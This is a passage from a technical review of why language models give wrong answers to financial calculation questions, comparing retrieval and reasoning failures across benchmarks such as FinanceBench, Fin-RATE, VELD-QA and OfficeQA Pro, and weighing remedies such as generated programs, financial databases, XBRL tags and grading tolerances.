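An error case from Chen and colleagues shows why the order is useful. The question was how many millions of dollars of a company's credit lines had been drawn. The correct program subtracts 554 from 746, but the model multiplied 554 by a million, even though its search had found all the needed facts. The formula would have helped a model that could not work out how to get the drawn amount from the two figures, while labelling the figures might not have.

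The order in which the correct figures and formula are supplied also affects the counts. If a model uses both the wrong year's revenue and the wrong formula, supplying the figures won't fix its answer, but supplying the formula afterwards will, so the table would record only a formula error. If the formula were supplied first, the same question would count as a selection error. Running both orders on part of the sample would show how many questions have more than one fault.

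Supplying only the figures a calculation needs can also reveal the formula. A model that receives equipment values for both 2018 and 2019 has a strong hint that it should average them. Gold pages can give similar hints, because someone who knew the answer chose them. Adding a few figures that the calculation doesn't need, such as total assets or the previous year's revenue, weakens the hint.

Repeating only the questions that the model got wrong saves money but produces false results when errors are partly random. Suppose the model has a 12% chance of failing any question on each attempt, and it fails 12 out of 100. If the tester asks those 12 again without any help, the model will get about 10 or 11 right. Had the tester supplied the figures on that second attempt, nearly all the failures would have looked like selection errors. Each condition should therefore cover every question, preferably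 several times.

### When the formula decides what to search for

These methods treat search and calculation as separate steps, which is reasonable for a system that searches once with the user's question. But an agent chooses its own searches, so if it gets the formula wrong, it may not retrieve the evidence it needs.

Suppose an agent has Activision's 2019 filing open and has to work out fixed asset turnover for 2018. The filing gives revenue of $7,500 million for 2018 and equipment of $282 million at the end of that year, but not the value at the end of 2017. To divide by the average of the two year-end values, the agent would have to open another filing. If it plans to divide by the 2018 year-end value instead, it already has both figures it expects to use, so it stops searching and answers 26.60. A check of its prompt would show that a needed page was missing and record a retrieval error,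 even though the agent found every figure it looked for.

Tang and colleagues saw a related problem in FinMMDocR, where systems that searched by similarity often missed pages with intermediate figures that the question did not mention. A system has to work out part of the calculation before it can search for such figures. One system that searched in repeated rounds covered more of the needed pages on most of the questions that the others had failed, though its overall accuracy was lower.

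A tester can separate the two causes by giving the agent the formula before its first search. If the agent then opens the other filing and answers correctly, the original failure probably began with the formula. If it tries to find the equipment value for 2017 and can't, the failure is in the search. Supplying the gold pages would not separate the two causes, because it could fix either failure.

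## How often do models fail when given the right pages?

In 2023, GPT-4-Turbo got 22 of FinanceBench's 150 public questions wrong even when the prompt included the evidence needed to answer them. In 2026, several research groups ran similar tests on newer models, mostly with harder questions. One recent model fails on about 6% of the FinanceBench questions, while the best models in three other tests fail on 18% to 56%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the questions involve and how strictly the researchers graded the answers.

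### Lookups and ratios

FinanceBench leaves little room for improvement. In May 2026, *AgenticRAG* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini correctly answered 141 of the 150 public questions (94%) with the full gold pages in the prompt. When it worked as an agent that had to find the pages itself among 84 filings, it answered 138 (92%). The three-question difference could easily be chance.

The agent could search the whole collection, look for particular words in one filing, open a filing at a chosen line, and summarize its findings to free space in the prompt. It had no calculator, so GPT-5-mini did the arithmetic itself. The agent used about 115,000 tokens per question, which is roughly the length of an average filing in the collection and almost eight times what a single search used.

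Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.8% with the same tools. The study gives 24% for a traditional pipeline and 33% for an agent with keyword search. Neither percentage is possible in a single run of 150 questions, so they may come from a different set-up.

The study doesn't separate lookups from calculations, but GPT-5-mini's total number of failures limits how badly it can have done on either. Luong and colleagues class 62 of the 150 questions as mainly calculations. If all nine of the model's failures with gold pages were among those 62, it still got 53 (85%) right. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the nine are likely to be lookups or questions with a disputable recorded answer, like the one about AES's inventory turnover.

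However, the questions and answers have been public since 2023, and newer models may have seen them in training. This could raise both the score with gold pages and the agent's score, and make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

### Comparisons between companies and years

The questions in *Fin-RATE*, published in August 2026, are less like lookups. The paper has 7,500 questions about 43 companies, split equally into three groups. Questions in the first group need a single passage, those comparing companies need 5.6 on average, and those following one company over several years need an average of 3.0. Each passage is about 2,600 words long, so the gold passages for a typical comparison total nearly 15,000 words.

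The researchers tested 17 models with gold evidence, and human experts answered the same questions. These are some of the results:

| Fully correct answers | One passage | Comparing companies | Following one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6% | 28.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
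| Fin-R1 | 57.5% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Average of the 17 models | 28.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |

The average score is 18.6 points lower on company comparisons than on single passages, and 14.4 points lower on questions about several years. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) The models differed widely, though. Fin-R1, an open model trained for finance, had the best score of all the models on single passages and the worst of those shown here on the other two groups, while GPT-5 scored about the same on all three. Web search probably doesn't explain GPT-5's similar scores across the groups, because GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with web search than without it on all three.

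GPT-5's level scores are partly a result of how the study counts. A panel of three language models graded each answer, and only fully correct answers count towards the score. An answer that is sound but leaves out something important is "partial" and earns nothing. The grades for GPT-5 look like this:

| GPT-5 with web search | One passage | Comparing companies | Following one company |
|---|---|---|---|
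| Correct | 43% | 44% | 44% |
| Partial | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Incorrect | 15% | 29% | 24% |
| Off-topic or empty | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

GPT-5 did worse when it had to combine passages. Its share of plainly incorrect answers nearly doubled on company comparisons, but this doesn't show in its score because its share of partial answers fell by about as much. If partial answers earned half a point, it would score 64% on single passages, 57% on comparisons and 59% on questions about several years.

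Even with half marks, Fin-R1 would still fall from 70% to 14% on comparisons. The researchers think its training on single documents taught it to fill gaps with numbers that fit familiar financial patterns. DeepSeek-V3 scored 3% on comparisons for a different reason. It gave an off-topic or empty response to 61% of those questions, so its score is a poor measure of how well it compares companies.

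Many of these failures don't involve calculation, since comparisons can be about risks, strategy or governance as well as financial performance. On questions about several years, 35% of the errors came from misunderstanding the question, often by summarizing each year instead of describing the trend. Other errors do involve figures. In one published example about the sources of a company's revenue, the model had the right two percentages, 70% and 65%, but assigned each to the wrong year. In another, the model made up values instead of calculating a current ratio from the current assets and current liabilities on the balance sheet, and it got the direction of the ratio's change wrong.

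### Fin-RATE's case against retrieval

The researchers also tested four of the models on 500 questions from each group, giving them five retrieved passages per question. No model got more than 27% right in any group. *Fin-RATE* compares this with the 57% and 44% that models reached with gold evidence, and concludes that retrieval is the main bottleneck.

That comparison mixes models. The 57% on single passages is Fin-R1's score, but the best score with retrieved passages, 26%, is GPT-5's. Fin-R1 itself scored at most 11% with retrieved passages. It makes more sense to compare GPT-5 with itself:

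| GPT-5 | One passage | Comparing companies | Following one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with gold evidence | 43% | 44% | 44% |
| Correct with the best search | 26% | 11% | 19% |
| Points lost to the search | 17 | 33 | 25 |
| Points lost even with gold evidence | 57 | 56 | 56 |

By this count, GPT-5 lost more points with gold evidence than it lost from having to search, on all three kinds of question. Searching probably lowered its scores on comparisons and multi-year questions by more than the table suggests. For those two groups, the researchers sampled only questions with at most five gold passages. These are likely to be easier than average, so GPT-5 might have scored above 44% on them with gold evidence. Its gold-evidence runs also had web search, while the paper lists plain GPT-5 for the others.

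The searches were poor. The best one found less than 10% of the passages needed for comparisons, even when it returned ten passages. For single-passage questions, the search behind GPT-5's best score returned the right passage in its top five results only 33% of the time. GPT-5 scored 26%, but it would have scored 14% if it had answered 43% of the questions with the right passage correctly and none of the others. It probably drew some answers from passages that nobody had marked, or from its training data.

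The same calculation gives the opposite result for Fin-R1. Its best search found the right passage 35% of the time. If Fin-R1 had answered those questions as accurately as it does with gold evidence, it would have scored 20%, but it scored only 11%. Missing evidence therefore doesn't explain all of the drop, and the four or five unneeded passages in the prompt apparently lowered the score too.

### Tables that models misread

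*VELD-QA*, from October 2026, tests newer models on images of pages instead of extracted text. Its 1,452 test questions cover charts, tables and complex page layouts in business reports, academic papers, manuals and other documents. Partly correct answers earn half a point. A search system picked the three retrieved pages, searching only the right document.

| Model | Gold pages | Three retrieved pages | All pages |
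|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.1% | 37.1% | 28.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 loses 7 points with retrieved pages. This understates the effect of searching because the chart questions come from single-page documents, so every setting supplies the same page. Averaged over only the other questions, the loss is about 10 points.

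Strong models lost those points mainly when the search missed a page. The search found every gold page for about 85% of the questions that weren't about charts. On that 85%, GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models scored 2 to 4 points lower than with gold pages alone. When a page was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. The older Gemini 2.5 models lost 20 to 26 points even when the search found every gold page. In 87% of those Gemini errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it, which counts as a reasoning error here.

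Even when given the right pages (gold pages), no model scored above 76% on table questions. With retrieved pages, the nine models scored on average 24.6 points lower on questions that require comparing table entries, and 28.2 points lower on those that require analysing them, than on questions that only require reading one entry. The gaps were similar with gold pages. This seems to match the earlier finding that calculated figures are harder than lookups, and the reason may be that the models can't do the calculations.

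However, many of the failures happen before any calculation. The annotators had copied tables into spreadsheets by hand. When the researchers added the relevant copy to the prompt as text, alongside the same gold pages, accuracy on table questions rose by 13 points for GPT-5.4 and 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The text made the numbers easier to read without making the arithmetic easier. The gain was largest on comparative questions, at 17 points, which makes sense if every extra cell is another chance to misread a number.

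Tables in financial reports were the hardest part of the test. With gold pages, the models averaged 28.9% on them, against 74.3% on tables in academic documents. With the copied tables, GPT-5.4 rose from 27.7% to 68.5% on financial tables but gained only about 6 points on academic ones. So more than half of the points GPT-5.4 lost on financial tables came from failing to read the right numbers from the page. Some of the gain may also come from knowing which table to use, because the researchers supplied only the relevant one.

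The errors that remain when a model has the right pages could come from the formula, the arithmetic or the choice of cell. They probably overstate how badly a current model calculates, because GPT-5.4 was tested with extended reasoning switched off. With the right pages, its answers averaged 38 tokens, which leaves hardly any room to write out a calculation.

These results are also weak evidence of how well models collect figures from different places. Only 15% of the table and layout questions cite more than one page, and the annotators did not check that every cited page was necessary.

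### Exact answers from Treasury tables

*OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026), a test from the software company Databricks, requires far more calculation. It has 133 questions about US Treasury Bulletins, government reports on public finances going back to 1939. The collection has 89,000 pages, many of them scans. A question may need one page or more than twenty, and 62% of the questions go beyond basic arithmetic. One asks for the slope and intercept of a straight line fitted to income tax receipts for 1929 to 1942, both to three decimal places.

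The tables in these documents cause some of the same problems as those in company filings. Units change, footnotes alter what a figure means, and later bulletins revise earlier numbers, as Activision did with its 2018 profit. The agents often took the first plausible figure they found, even when told to use the latest revision.

The table shows scores for models given text that Databricks' own software had extracted from the pages. The agents could run programs, and every set-up allowed web searches for outside figures such as inflation rates.

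| Model | Single answer, gold pages | Agent, gold pages | Agent, whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 66.9% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.4% | 46.6% | 29.3% |

When given the right pages, the best agent still failed on a third of the questions. Most of these errors came from rounding too early or from using the wrong formula for harder statistical questions, such as calculating sample variance when the question required population variance. Agents also took values from the wrong row or column, and they struggled with charts because the extracted text omitted them.

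Two features of the test lower these scores. The grading is exact, so 543.1 million is wrong if the recorded answer is 543 million. The researchers also removed 113 of 246 candidate questions because two earlier agents had both answered them correctly. If the Claude agent had received the gold pages for all 246 and got those 113 right, its score would be 82% instead of 67%. The 82% is a better guide to how often an agent fails on ordinary questions about these bulletins.

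The format of the documents affected scores here too. The GPT-5.4 agent scored 36% when searching the whole collection as original PDFs. It scored 55% when given only the gold pages, still as PDFs, and 56% when searching the whole collection as clean text. Clean text helped GPT-5.4 about as much as a perfect search. Databricks sells the software that produced the text, but the effect is large and fits what *VELD-QA* found with tables copied by hand. The Claude agent gained only 6 points from clean text, whether it searched the collection or was given the gold pages.

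Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also gave three human annotators the gold pages for 30 questions from the larger set. The annotators averaged 51%, while the three agents averaged 71% on the same pages. The annotators' most common mistake was picking a similar but wrong figure, such as total public debt securities instead of total interest-bearing public debt. They were not finance experts, and the exact grading counted typing mistakes and wrong units as errors. In *Fin-RATE*, by contrast, human experts scored 83% to 92%, far above every model. How models compare with people on this work therefore depends a lot on who the people are and how the answers are graded.

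### Questions that span many pages

None of these tests measures how much harder a calculation becomes just because its figures are on separate pages. In Fin-RATE, questions with more passages also have a different subject and often a longer answer. In OfficeQA Pro, the easy questions that the researchers removed tended to need both fewer pages and simpler arithmetic.

The questions in *FinMRAGBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) would suit such a comparison. Experts verified 887 questions about company annual reports, and most need evidence from several pages and documents. *VELD-QA* puts the share that needs more than one page at 89%. Yang and colleagues found that existing systems struggled both to retrieve all the evidence and to reason about it. An agent they trained on examples of multi-step analysis did best overall. These results support the idea that scattered evidence causes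 both kinds of error, but they don't show how often models reason incorrectly once they have every page.

The best model scored 58% on Tang and colleagues' FinMMDocR, where two thirds of the questions need more than one page. The model received whole documents and had to find the relevant pages, so this score also mixes failures to find figures with mistakes in using them. It therefore can't be compared with the 94% on FinanceBench as a measure of reasoning alone.

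### What remains once the search is perfect

Weak retrieval was largely to blame for wrong answers about company accounts in the plain pipelines of 2023. It explains a smaller share of the errors made by the strongest system in each 2026 test that measured performance both with search and with the right pages supplied. The Fin-RATE row covers comparisons between companies, the type of question where searching lowered accuracy most.

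| Test | System | Points lost to the search | Points lost even with gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | GPT-5-mini agent | 2 | 6 |
| VELD-QA | Claude Opus 5.5, three retrieved pages | 7 | 18 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 agent, clean text | 13 | 33 |
| Fin-RATE | GPT-5, five retrieved passages | 33 | 56 |

In every row, the model misses more points with gold evidence than it loses by switching to search. The comparison tends to count errors caused by clutter against the search, as well as those caused by missing pages, so the way it counts errors doesn't explain this result. The result does depend on a capable model and a reasonable search, and a system with a much worse search could easily show the opposite.

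The failure rates in the last column reflect more than reasoning errors. Fin-RATE gives no credit for partial answers, and if only incorrect, off-topic and empty answers count as failures, GPT-5's failure rate on comparisons falls from 56% to 29%. OfficeQA Pro left out the questions that agents found easy, and putting them back would reduce its failure rate from 33% to about 18%. With these two changes, the four rates range from 6% to 29% instead of from 6% to 56%. VELD-QA also tested the newest models, while Fin-RATE's result is for GPT-5, which dates from 2025, so Fin-RATE probably understates what current models can do.

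The remaining differences in failure rate mostly reflect the task. Capable models with the right pages seldom fail at a lookup or a simple ratio from an annual report, and the failure rate on the calculated questions in FinanceBench is at most 15%. When models have to answer immediately from images of tables in financial reports, they can fail well over half the time, mostly because they misread the tables. With clean text and harder statistics, the main causes of failure are errors in formulas and rounding. Models fail more often on comparisons of several companies than on any of these tasks except the financial tables, but often because the answer is incomplete or misses the point of the question.

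Questions about the same ratio can have very different failure rates, because each extra figure adds a risk of misreading. A model that misread 1% of figures independently and made no other mistakes would get Activision's fixed asset turnover, which uses three figures, right 97% of the time. Comparing that ratio across five companies takes 15 figures, and the model would read all of them correctly only 86% of the time.

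## Do code and structured data remove the errors?

To reduce wrong ratios, a developer can have a computer do the arithmetic, supply the formula, or give the model figures labeled with their period and unit. These remedies address different mistakes. The table lists some of the wrong answers to the Activision question, where the correct fixed asset turnover for 2019 is 24.26, along with the remedy that should prevent each one.

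| Mistake | Answer | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the carried 1 in 282 + 253 | 29.83 | Running a program |
| Rounds the average before dividing | 24.21 | Running a program |
| Divides by year-end equipment | 25.65 | Supplying the formula |
| Takes revenue for 2017 | 26.23 | Labelling each figure with its period |
| Takes revenue alone to be in thousands | 0.02 | Labelling each figure with its unit |

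Real systems don't separate the remedies this neatly, and some remedies introduce mistakes of their own.

### Letting a computer do the arithmetic

In program-of-thought prompting, the model writes a short program and a computer runs it. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, proposed this as an alternative to having the model reason and do its sums in ordinary text. For the Activision question, the program could be:

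```python
revenue_2019 = 6489
ppe_2018 = 282
ppe_2019 = 253
average_ppe = (ppe_2018 + ppe_2019) / 2
answer = revenue_2019 / average_ppe
```

The result is 24.2579, which rounds to 24.26. Suppose the model reads revenue from the 2018 column instead. The first line becomes `revenue_2019 = 7500` and the other four stay the same. The program still runs, but it returns 28.04. Variable names have no effect on the result, so the computer can't detect that 7,500 is the wrong year's figure. A person could catch the mistake by comparing the first line with the filing, which is easier than searching for it in a paragraph of prose.

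Chen, Ma and colleagues tested the method on FinQA, the questions about pages from earnings reports, and on school mathematics from GSM8K.

| Model and test | Calculates in text | Writes a program |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, FinQA | 40.4% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4, FinQA | 58.2% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 92.0% | 97.2% |

They attribute the large gain on FinQA mainly to models miscalculating with large numbers, such as figures in the millions. They accepted text answers within 0.1% of the right one, so tiny rounding differences can't explain the gain.

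The gain for GPT-4 may be smaller than the table suggests. Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025), in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, ran the same method with GPT-4 and got 69.4% instead of 74.0%. Some of the gain may also come from how a program sets out the steps. On GSM8K, a calculator that corrected the sums in Codex's written reasoning raised its score from 63.1% to 65.4%, while writing a program raised it to 71.6%. Chen, Ma and colleagues attribute the calculator's smaller gain to the rigid way it corrected the text. They didn't test the calculator on FinQA, so it isn't clear how much of the FinQA gain is due to arithmetic alone.

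They also had Codex write 40 programs for each question and took the most common answer. This added 8 points on GSM8K but less than 4 on FinQA. Voting should remove most random slips, so Codex probably made many of the remaining FinQA mistakes repeatedly.

### A hundred failures with the arithmetic done

Khatuya and colleagues tried to reduce those remaining mistakes in two ways. A small model first picked out the relevant facts, because GPT-4 often used the wrong figures when it received all the text and tables at once. GPT-4 then wrote the program using four worked examples chosen to suit the question. The system answered 75.3% of FinQA's test questions correctly, compared with 71.8% when it used the same examples for every question.

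The researchers then reviewed 100 of the system's errors. In 9, the small model had failed to supply the right facts. In 7, the question or its recorded answer was faulty. They classed the other 84 as logical errors, meaning the facts were right but the reasoning or computation was wrong. Since a computer did the arithmetic, few of the 84 can be slips in addition or division.

Some were disagreements about the form of the answer. In one, a company had lease obligations of $148 million for 2011 and $124 million for 2012, and the question asked for the variation. The program subtracted the first from the second and gave −24, but the recorded answer was 24. In another, only the recorded answer was a percentage. Khatuya and colleagues don't divide the 84 further, so their review doesn't show how many came from a wrong formula and how many from taking the wrong figure from the right facts.

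The system failed on about 25% of questions. Missing facts account for failures on roughly 2% of all questions, and logical errors for about 21%. Choosing the facts perfectly would raise its score only to about 77.5%. We can learn little from this about searching whole filings, because FinQA supplies the right page.

Accuracy still fell as the number of steps rose, from 81% when the reference program had one step to 73% with two and 52% with more than two. The accuracy of the system released with FinQA in 2021 fell from 68% to 23% over a similar range, so newer models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. Accuracy was also higher when all the facts came from a table (81%) than when they all came from text (68%) or when a question needed both (63%).

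### Programs that also search

A program can also retrieve the figures it needs for a calculation. In *SEC-QA*, Lai, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write programs that did this using three ready-made functions. The first selected filings by company, type and year, the second searched those filings for relevant pages, and the third used a language model to extract a single value from the pages. To calculate Activision's turnover ratio, such a program would select the 2019 annual filing, then look up revenue and each equipment value separately.

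This was compared with a plain search and with programs that had to search every filing at once. An answer counted as correct if it was within 1% of the recorded value.

| System | One reported figure | Several filings (135 questions) | Unreported metric (24 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 56% | 30% | 8% |
| Program, searching all filings | 32% | 53% | 38% |
| Program, selecting filings first | 90% | 80% | 33% |

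The middle column includes questions such as how much a company paid in dividends over several years. Splitting these questions into single lookups helped, and selecting the right filings by company and year helped further. But on questions about one reported figure, programs without that selection step did worse than the plain search, so code alone was no advantage there.

For example, on a question about how many people Adobe employed in 2022, three of the plain search's top four pages came from Adobe's annual filings for 2012, 2014 and 2015, and the fourth came from a 2020 announcement. Only the program that selected filings first found the right page among the near-copies. This remedy therefore removes retrieval errors, as well as selection errors that start with a page from the wrong year.

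It did not help with the last column, where 38% and 33% are nine and eight correct answers out of 24. These questions asked for metrics such as revenue per employee without giving a formula, and the answer did not appear in the filing. Lai and colleagues found that the programs looked up each component, but some components were themselves calculated metrics and others didn't exist for the company. One program needed to add long-term debt and long-term leases to get total debt. It extracted the debt figure for both, so the total was wrong even though the addition was correct.

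These results are from a late-2023 GPT-4 model, and a current model would probably know more of the formulas. The programs also needed about four times as many language model calls as the plain search.

### Models that calculate without code

Reasoning models can do much of this arithmetic without running a program. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* includes 374 multiple-choice calculation questions from the Chartered Financial Analyst exams. The researchers asked each question once without help and once with five passages from the official curriculum, which could supply a missing definition or formula.

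| Correct calculation questions, of 374 | No help | With curriculum passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 167 (45%) | 156 (42%) |
| o3-mini | 331 (89%) | 342 (91%) |
| o1 | 346 (93%) | 349 (93%) |

The passages made little difference to any of the three models. They helped slightly more on the 1,186 conceptual questions, where each model gained 2 or 3 points.

The gap between GPT-4o and the two reasoning models is far larger. With the passages supplied, the researchers traced 51 of GPT-4o's wrong answers to a miscalculation, against 7 for o3-mini and 5 for o1. Without help, o1 got 93% of the calculations and 91% of the conceptual questions right, and o3-mini got 89% and 81%. These results contradict the paper's statement that all three models do better on conceptual questions than on calculations.

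Training models to reason before they answer therefore seems to remove most calculation errors, at least on questions like these. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, though, because the prompt asked for the chosen option first and then a short explanation. GPT-4o had to choose before writing any working, while o1 and o3-mini could work the problem out beforehand. In 111 of GPT-4o's 428 failures with the passages, its reasoning was entirely correct but it had picked the wrong option. This happened to o1 only three times. GPT-4o might have done much better if the prompt had asked for the explanation first.

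An exam also makes calculation easier. Each question comes with the figures it needs, at the higher levels in a case description of a few paragraphs and tables, so the model never has to find them in a 250-page filing. There are only three options, so a model that makes a small rounding error will usually still choose the right one. A score of about 90% shows that a model can apply a formula to figures it is given, but the exam doesn't test whether it would take the right figures from a filing.

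### Asking a database for the figure

Another remedy is to take figures from a database that analysts have already checked instead of from the filing. Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, tested this with 500 questions, each about a single figure. The agents could look up a company, list its available metrics, request values for particular periods, and search the web. In a second set-up, they could only search the web.

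| Model, with reasoning on | Web search only | With the database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |

Claude's 71-point gain is not typical. Its search tool showed only snippets of web pages, and Claude left 55% of the questions unanswered even when it had found relevant information. The other two models' gains of about 20 points are a better guide to what a database adds. Even these may overstate the benefit, since Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, the company that runs the database, and drew the questions and answers from it.

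Claude Opus 4.5 made 46 errors with the database, and Kim and Huang traced each one:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong period | 29 |
| Wrong metric | 9 |
| Wrong sign | 1 |
| Other | 7 |

The period errors mostly come from differing conventions for naming fiscal years. Many Japanese companies' fiscal years run from April to March. Daloopa names a year after the calendar year in which it starts, so it files the twelve months from April 2022 to March 2023 under 2022. An agent asked about the fiscal year ended March 2023 requested 2023 and received figures for the year ending March 2024. FinanceBench names years by when they end, so the agent's choice would have been right there. Claude was right about 96% of the time on companies whose year ends in December, where both conventions agree. It was right 65% of the time on companies whose year ends in March, though there were only 17 such questions.

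Quarters cause similar problems. Smith & Wesson's fiscal year ends in April, so its fourth quarter of fiscal 2015 ended in April 2015. An agent that requests the fourth calendar quarter gets figures for October to December instead. Forecasts are even harder, because the database lists them under the period when the company announced them. When asked for the lowest revenue that the software company Domo had forecast for one quarter, agents tended to request that quarter and get $60 million, from a later announcement, instead of the correct $56.5 million.

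These count as retrieval errors. Kim and Huang argue that better database documentation would prevent most of them. If it prevented all 29, Claude's score would rise to 96.6%. Agents also made mistakes that a database can't prevent. Some retrieved the right half-year figure and then "corrected" it by splitting it across calendar years.

None of the 500 questions asks for a ratio. If Claude found each of three figures correctly 90.8% of the time and its errors were independent, it would find all three 75% of the time. But an agent that misunderstands a company's fiscal year will probably take every figure from the same wrong year. The resulting ratio would be hard to recognize as wrong because it would be correct for that year.

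### Tags inside the filing

American filings already contain much of what such a database adds. Companies submit their financial statements both in a form for people to read and in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format that software can read. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) explains that each number in XBRL comes with a tag for what it measures, the period it covers, its unit and how the company rounded it. For Activision's 2019 revenue, the period would be January 1 to December 31, 2019, and the unit would be US dollars.

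Exact dates avoid the problem with fiscal-year names, because April 2022 to March 2023 is the same period whatever a company calls it. In Nandula's tests of small models, 87% of the wrong answers that passed every check had the wrong scale, period or column. XBRL tags could prevent at most these errors, and only if the model requested the right period. But Nandula used XBRL only to grade the answers, so the study doesn't measure how much the tags would help a model that could see them.

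Tags also have problems. Companies can create their own tags when the shared dictionary lacks a suitable one. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) notes that differences in how tags map to a filing can make the extracted value differ from the printed one. A figure for one product or segment has the same tag as the company's total, plus a marker for the segment, so a program that looked only at the tag could mistake a segment's revenue for the whole company's. If a company doesn't report a ratio, the model still has to know the formula to calculate it.

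If a check ignores period and unit, letting the model retry after failing it can increase the number of wrong answers that pass. When an answer failed one of Nandula's checks, the model was told which check it had failed and tried once more. Accuracy rose by up to 4 points, but the number of wrong answers that passed every check did not fall for any model, and for Gemma-3-12B it rose from 117 to 134. A wrong value can pass such a check if the model finds a line that contains it. Nandula suggests also requiring models to quote the column heading and the statement of units.

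### Evidence that carries its period and unit

In *FINNEXTASSIST*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that labels each piece of evidence it retrieves with its type, source, period, and unit or currency. Ready-made calculators outside the language model then handle ratios, investment returns and currency conversion.

On 50 public questions about SEC filings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56.7% in the benchmark's standard set-up and 77.4% inside this agent. Because there were only 50 questions, the 21-point gain has a margin of error of about 18 points. The agent also differed from the standard set-up in its data sources, planning and final checks, so the gain can't all be attributed to the labels.

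A second test gives a better idea of which parts helped. It scores reports on 64 companies in eight markets, with separate marks for recognizing figures and calculating with them. Li and colleagues removed two helper models from the agent. One reads tables, matches equivalent lines such as "revenue" and its Chinese and Japanese names, and converts figures to the same units and signs. The other puts prices, news and filings on a common timeline and settles conflicts between sources.

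| Helpers in use | Recognizing figures | Calculating |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 66.5 | 55.0 |
| Tables only | 75.9 | 61.1 |
| Timeline only | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| Both | 76.1 | 75.0 |

The researchers removed only the helpers, so the calculators should have been available in every row. The calculation score still rose by 20 points when both helpers prepared the evidence. Much of what looks like poor calculation therefore begins with figures that don't match in name, unit or date. Every row apparently also had the basic labels for period and unit, so the test doesn't show what those labels contribute on their own.

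Replacing the main model mostly affected calculation. With both helpers in place, GPT-4o-mini recognized figures about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (75.8 against 76.1), but it scored 67.5 on calculation against Claude's 75.0. Well-prepared evidence let the weaker model read figures about as accurately as the stronger one, but it was still worse at deciding which figures to use and which calculator to run.

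## When should a calculated answer count as correct?

A figure read off a page can be checked against its printed value, but a calculated figure usually has none. The grader has to decide how much rounding to allow, whether 1.9% and 0.019 are the same answer, and which definition of the ratio applies. A grader who gets these decisions wrong will reject some correct answers. In a gold-evidence test, those rejections look like reasoning errors because no evidence was missing, so harsh grading can make calculation look harder for models than it is. This problem affects derived metrics most. Lenient grading can also distort the results by hiding real mistakes.

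### How much rounding to allow

Researchers differ widely in how much error they allow. Tang and colleagues accept answers within 0.2% of the reference, Lai and colleagues within 1%, Kobeissi and Langlais within about 3% and *FinChain* within 5%. The table applies these limits to three answers about Activision's fixed asset turnover, for which the reference is 24.26.

| Answer | What the model did | Off by | 0.2% limit | 1% limit | 3% limit | 5% limit |
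|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.21 | Rounded the average too early | 0.2% | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 23.89 | Used net bookings for revenue | 1.5% | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 25.65 | Used year-end equipment | 5.7% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The two wider limits accept net bookings, which is the wrong quantity, and reject the year-end version, which many analysts would defend. No tolerance can fix this, because the size of an error is weak evidence of its cause. The strict limit is also inconsistent, since it narrowly rejects 24.21 but would accept the same mistake written as 24.213.

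*FinChain* takes its 5% tolerance from auditing, where auditors generally treat deviations below 5% of a base such as earnings as immaterial. But materiality depends on whether an error would matter to someone reading the accounts. A model that confuses net bookings with revenue may be 1.5% off for one company and 30% off for another.

A percentage limit is also much stricter for growth rates than for ratios. Amazon's revenue grew 30.8% in 2017. If a model read that year's revenue as 1% higher than it was, it would calculate growth of 32.1%, which is about 4% above the correct rate. For a company that grew 2%, the same misreading would give about 3%, which is about 50% above the correct rate.

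The reference answer is often rounded as well. FinanceBench gives AES's return on assets for 2022 as −0.02, which could be rounded from anything between −0.015 and −0.025. A 1% tolerance around −0.02 would reject −0.017, even if that were the exact value before rounding. It is safer to round the model's answer to the number of decimal places the question asks for and then compare.

### Percentages, units and signs

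One FinanceBench question asks for 3M's net property, plant and equipment in billions of dollars, and the reference answer is $8.70. A model that answers $8,700 million is right. The people who graded the 2023 test would have accepted that answer, but a program that compares 8,700 with 8.70 would mark it wrong.

Percentage changes cause more trouble, because "up 3%" can mean a relative change or a change in percentage points. The reference answers in the Hugging Face copy of the questions use both meanings for the same company. When Amcor's quick ratio rose from 0.67 to 0.69, the reference answer gave the relative change, a "3.4% jump". When its gross margin fell from 19.4% to 18.5%, the reference answer gave the change in percentage points, a decline of 0.8%, although the relative decline was 4.4%. A model that used one convention throughout would fail to match one of the two answers.

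The reference answer for gross margin also expresses the minus sign with the word "decline" and gives the number as 0.8, so a program that compares only numbers would mark −0.8 as wrong.

### Average or year-end

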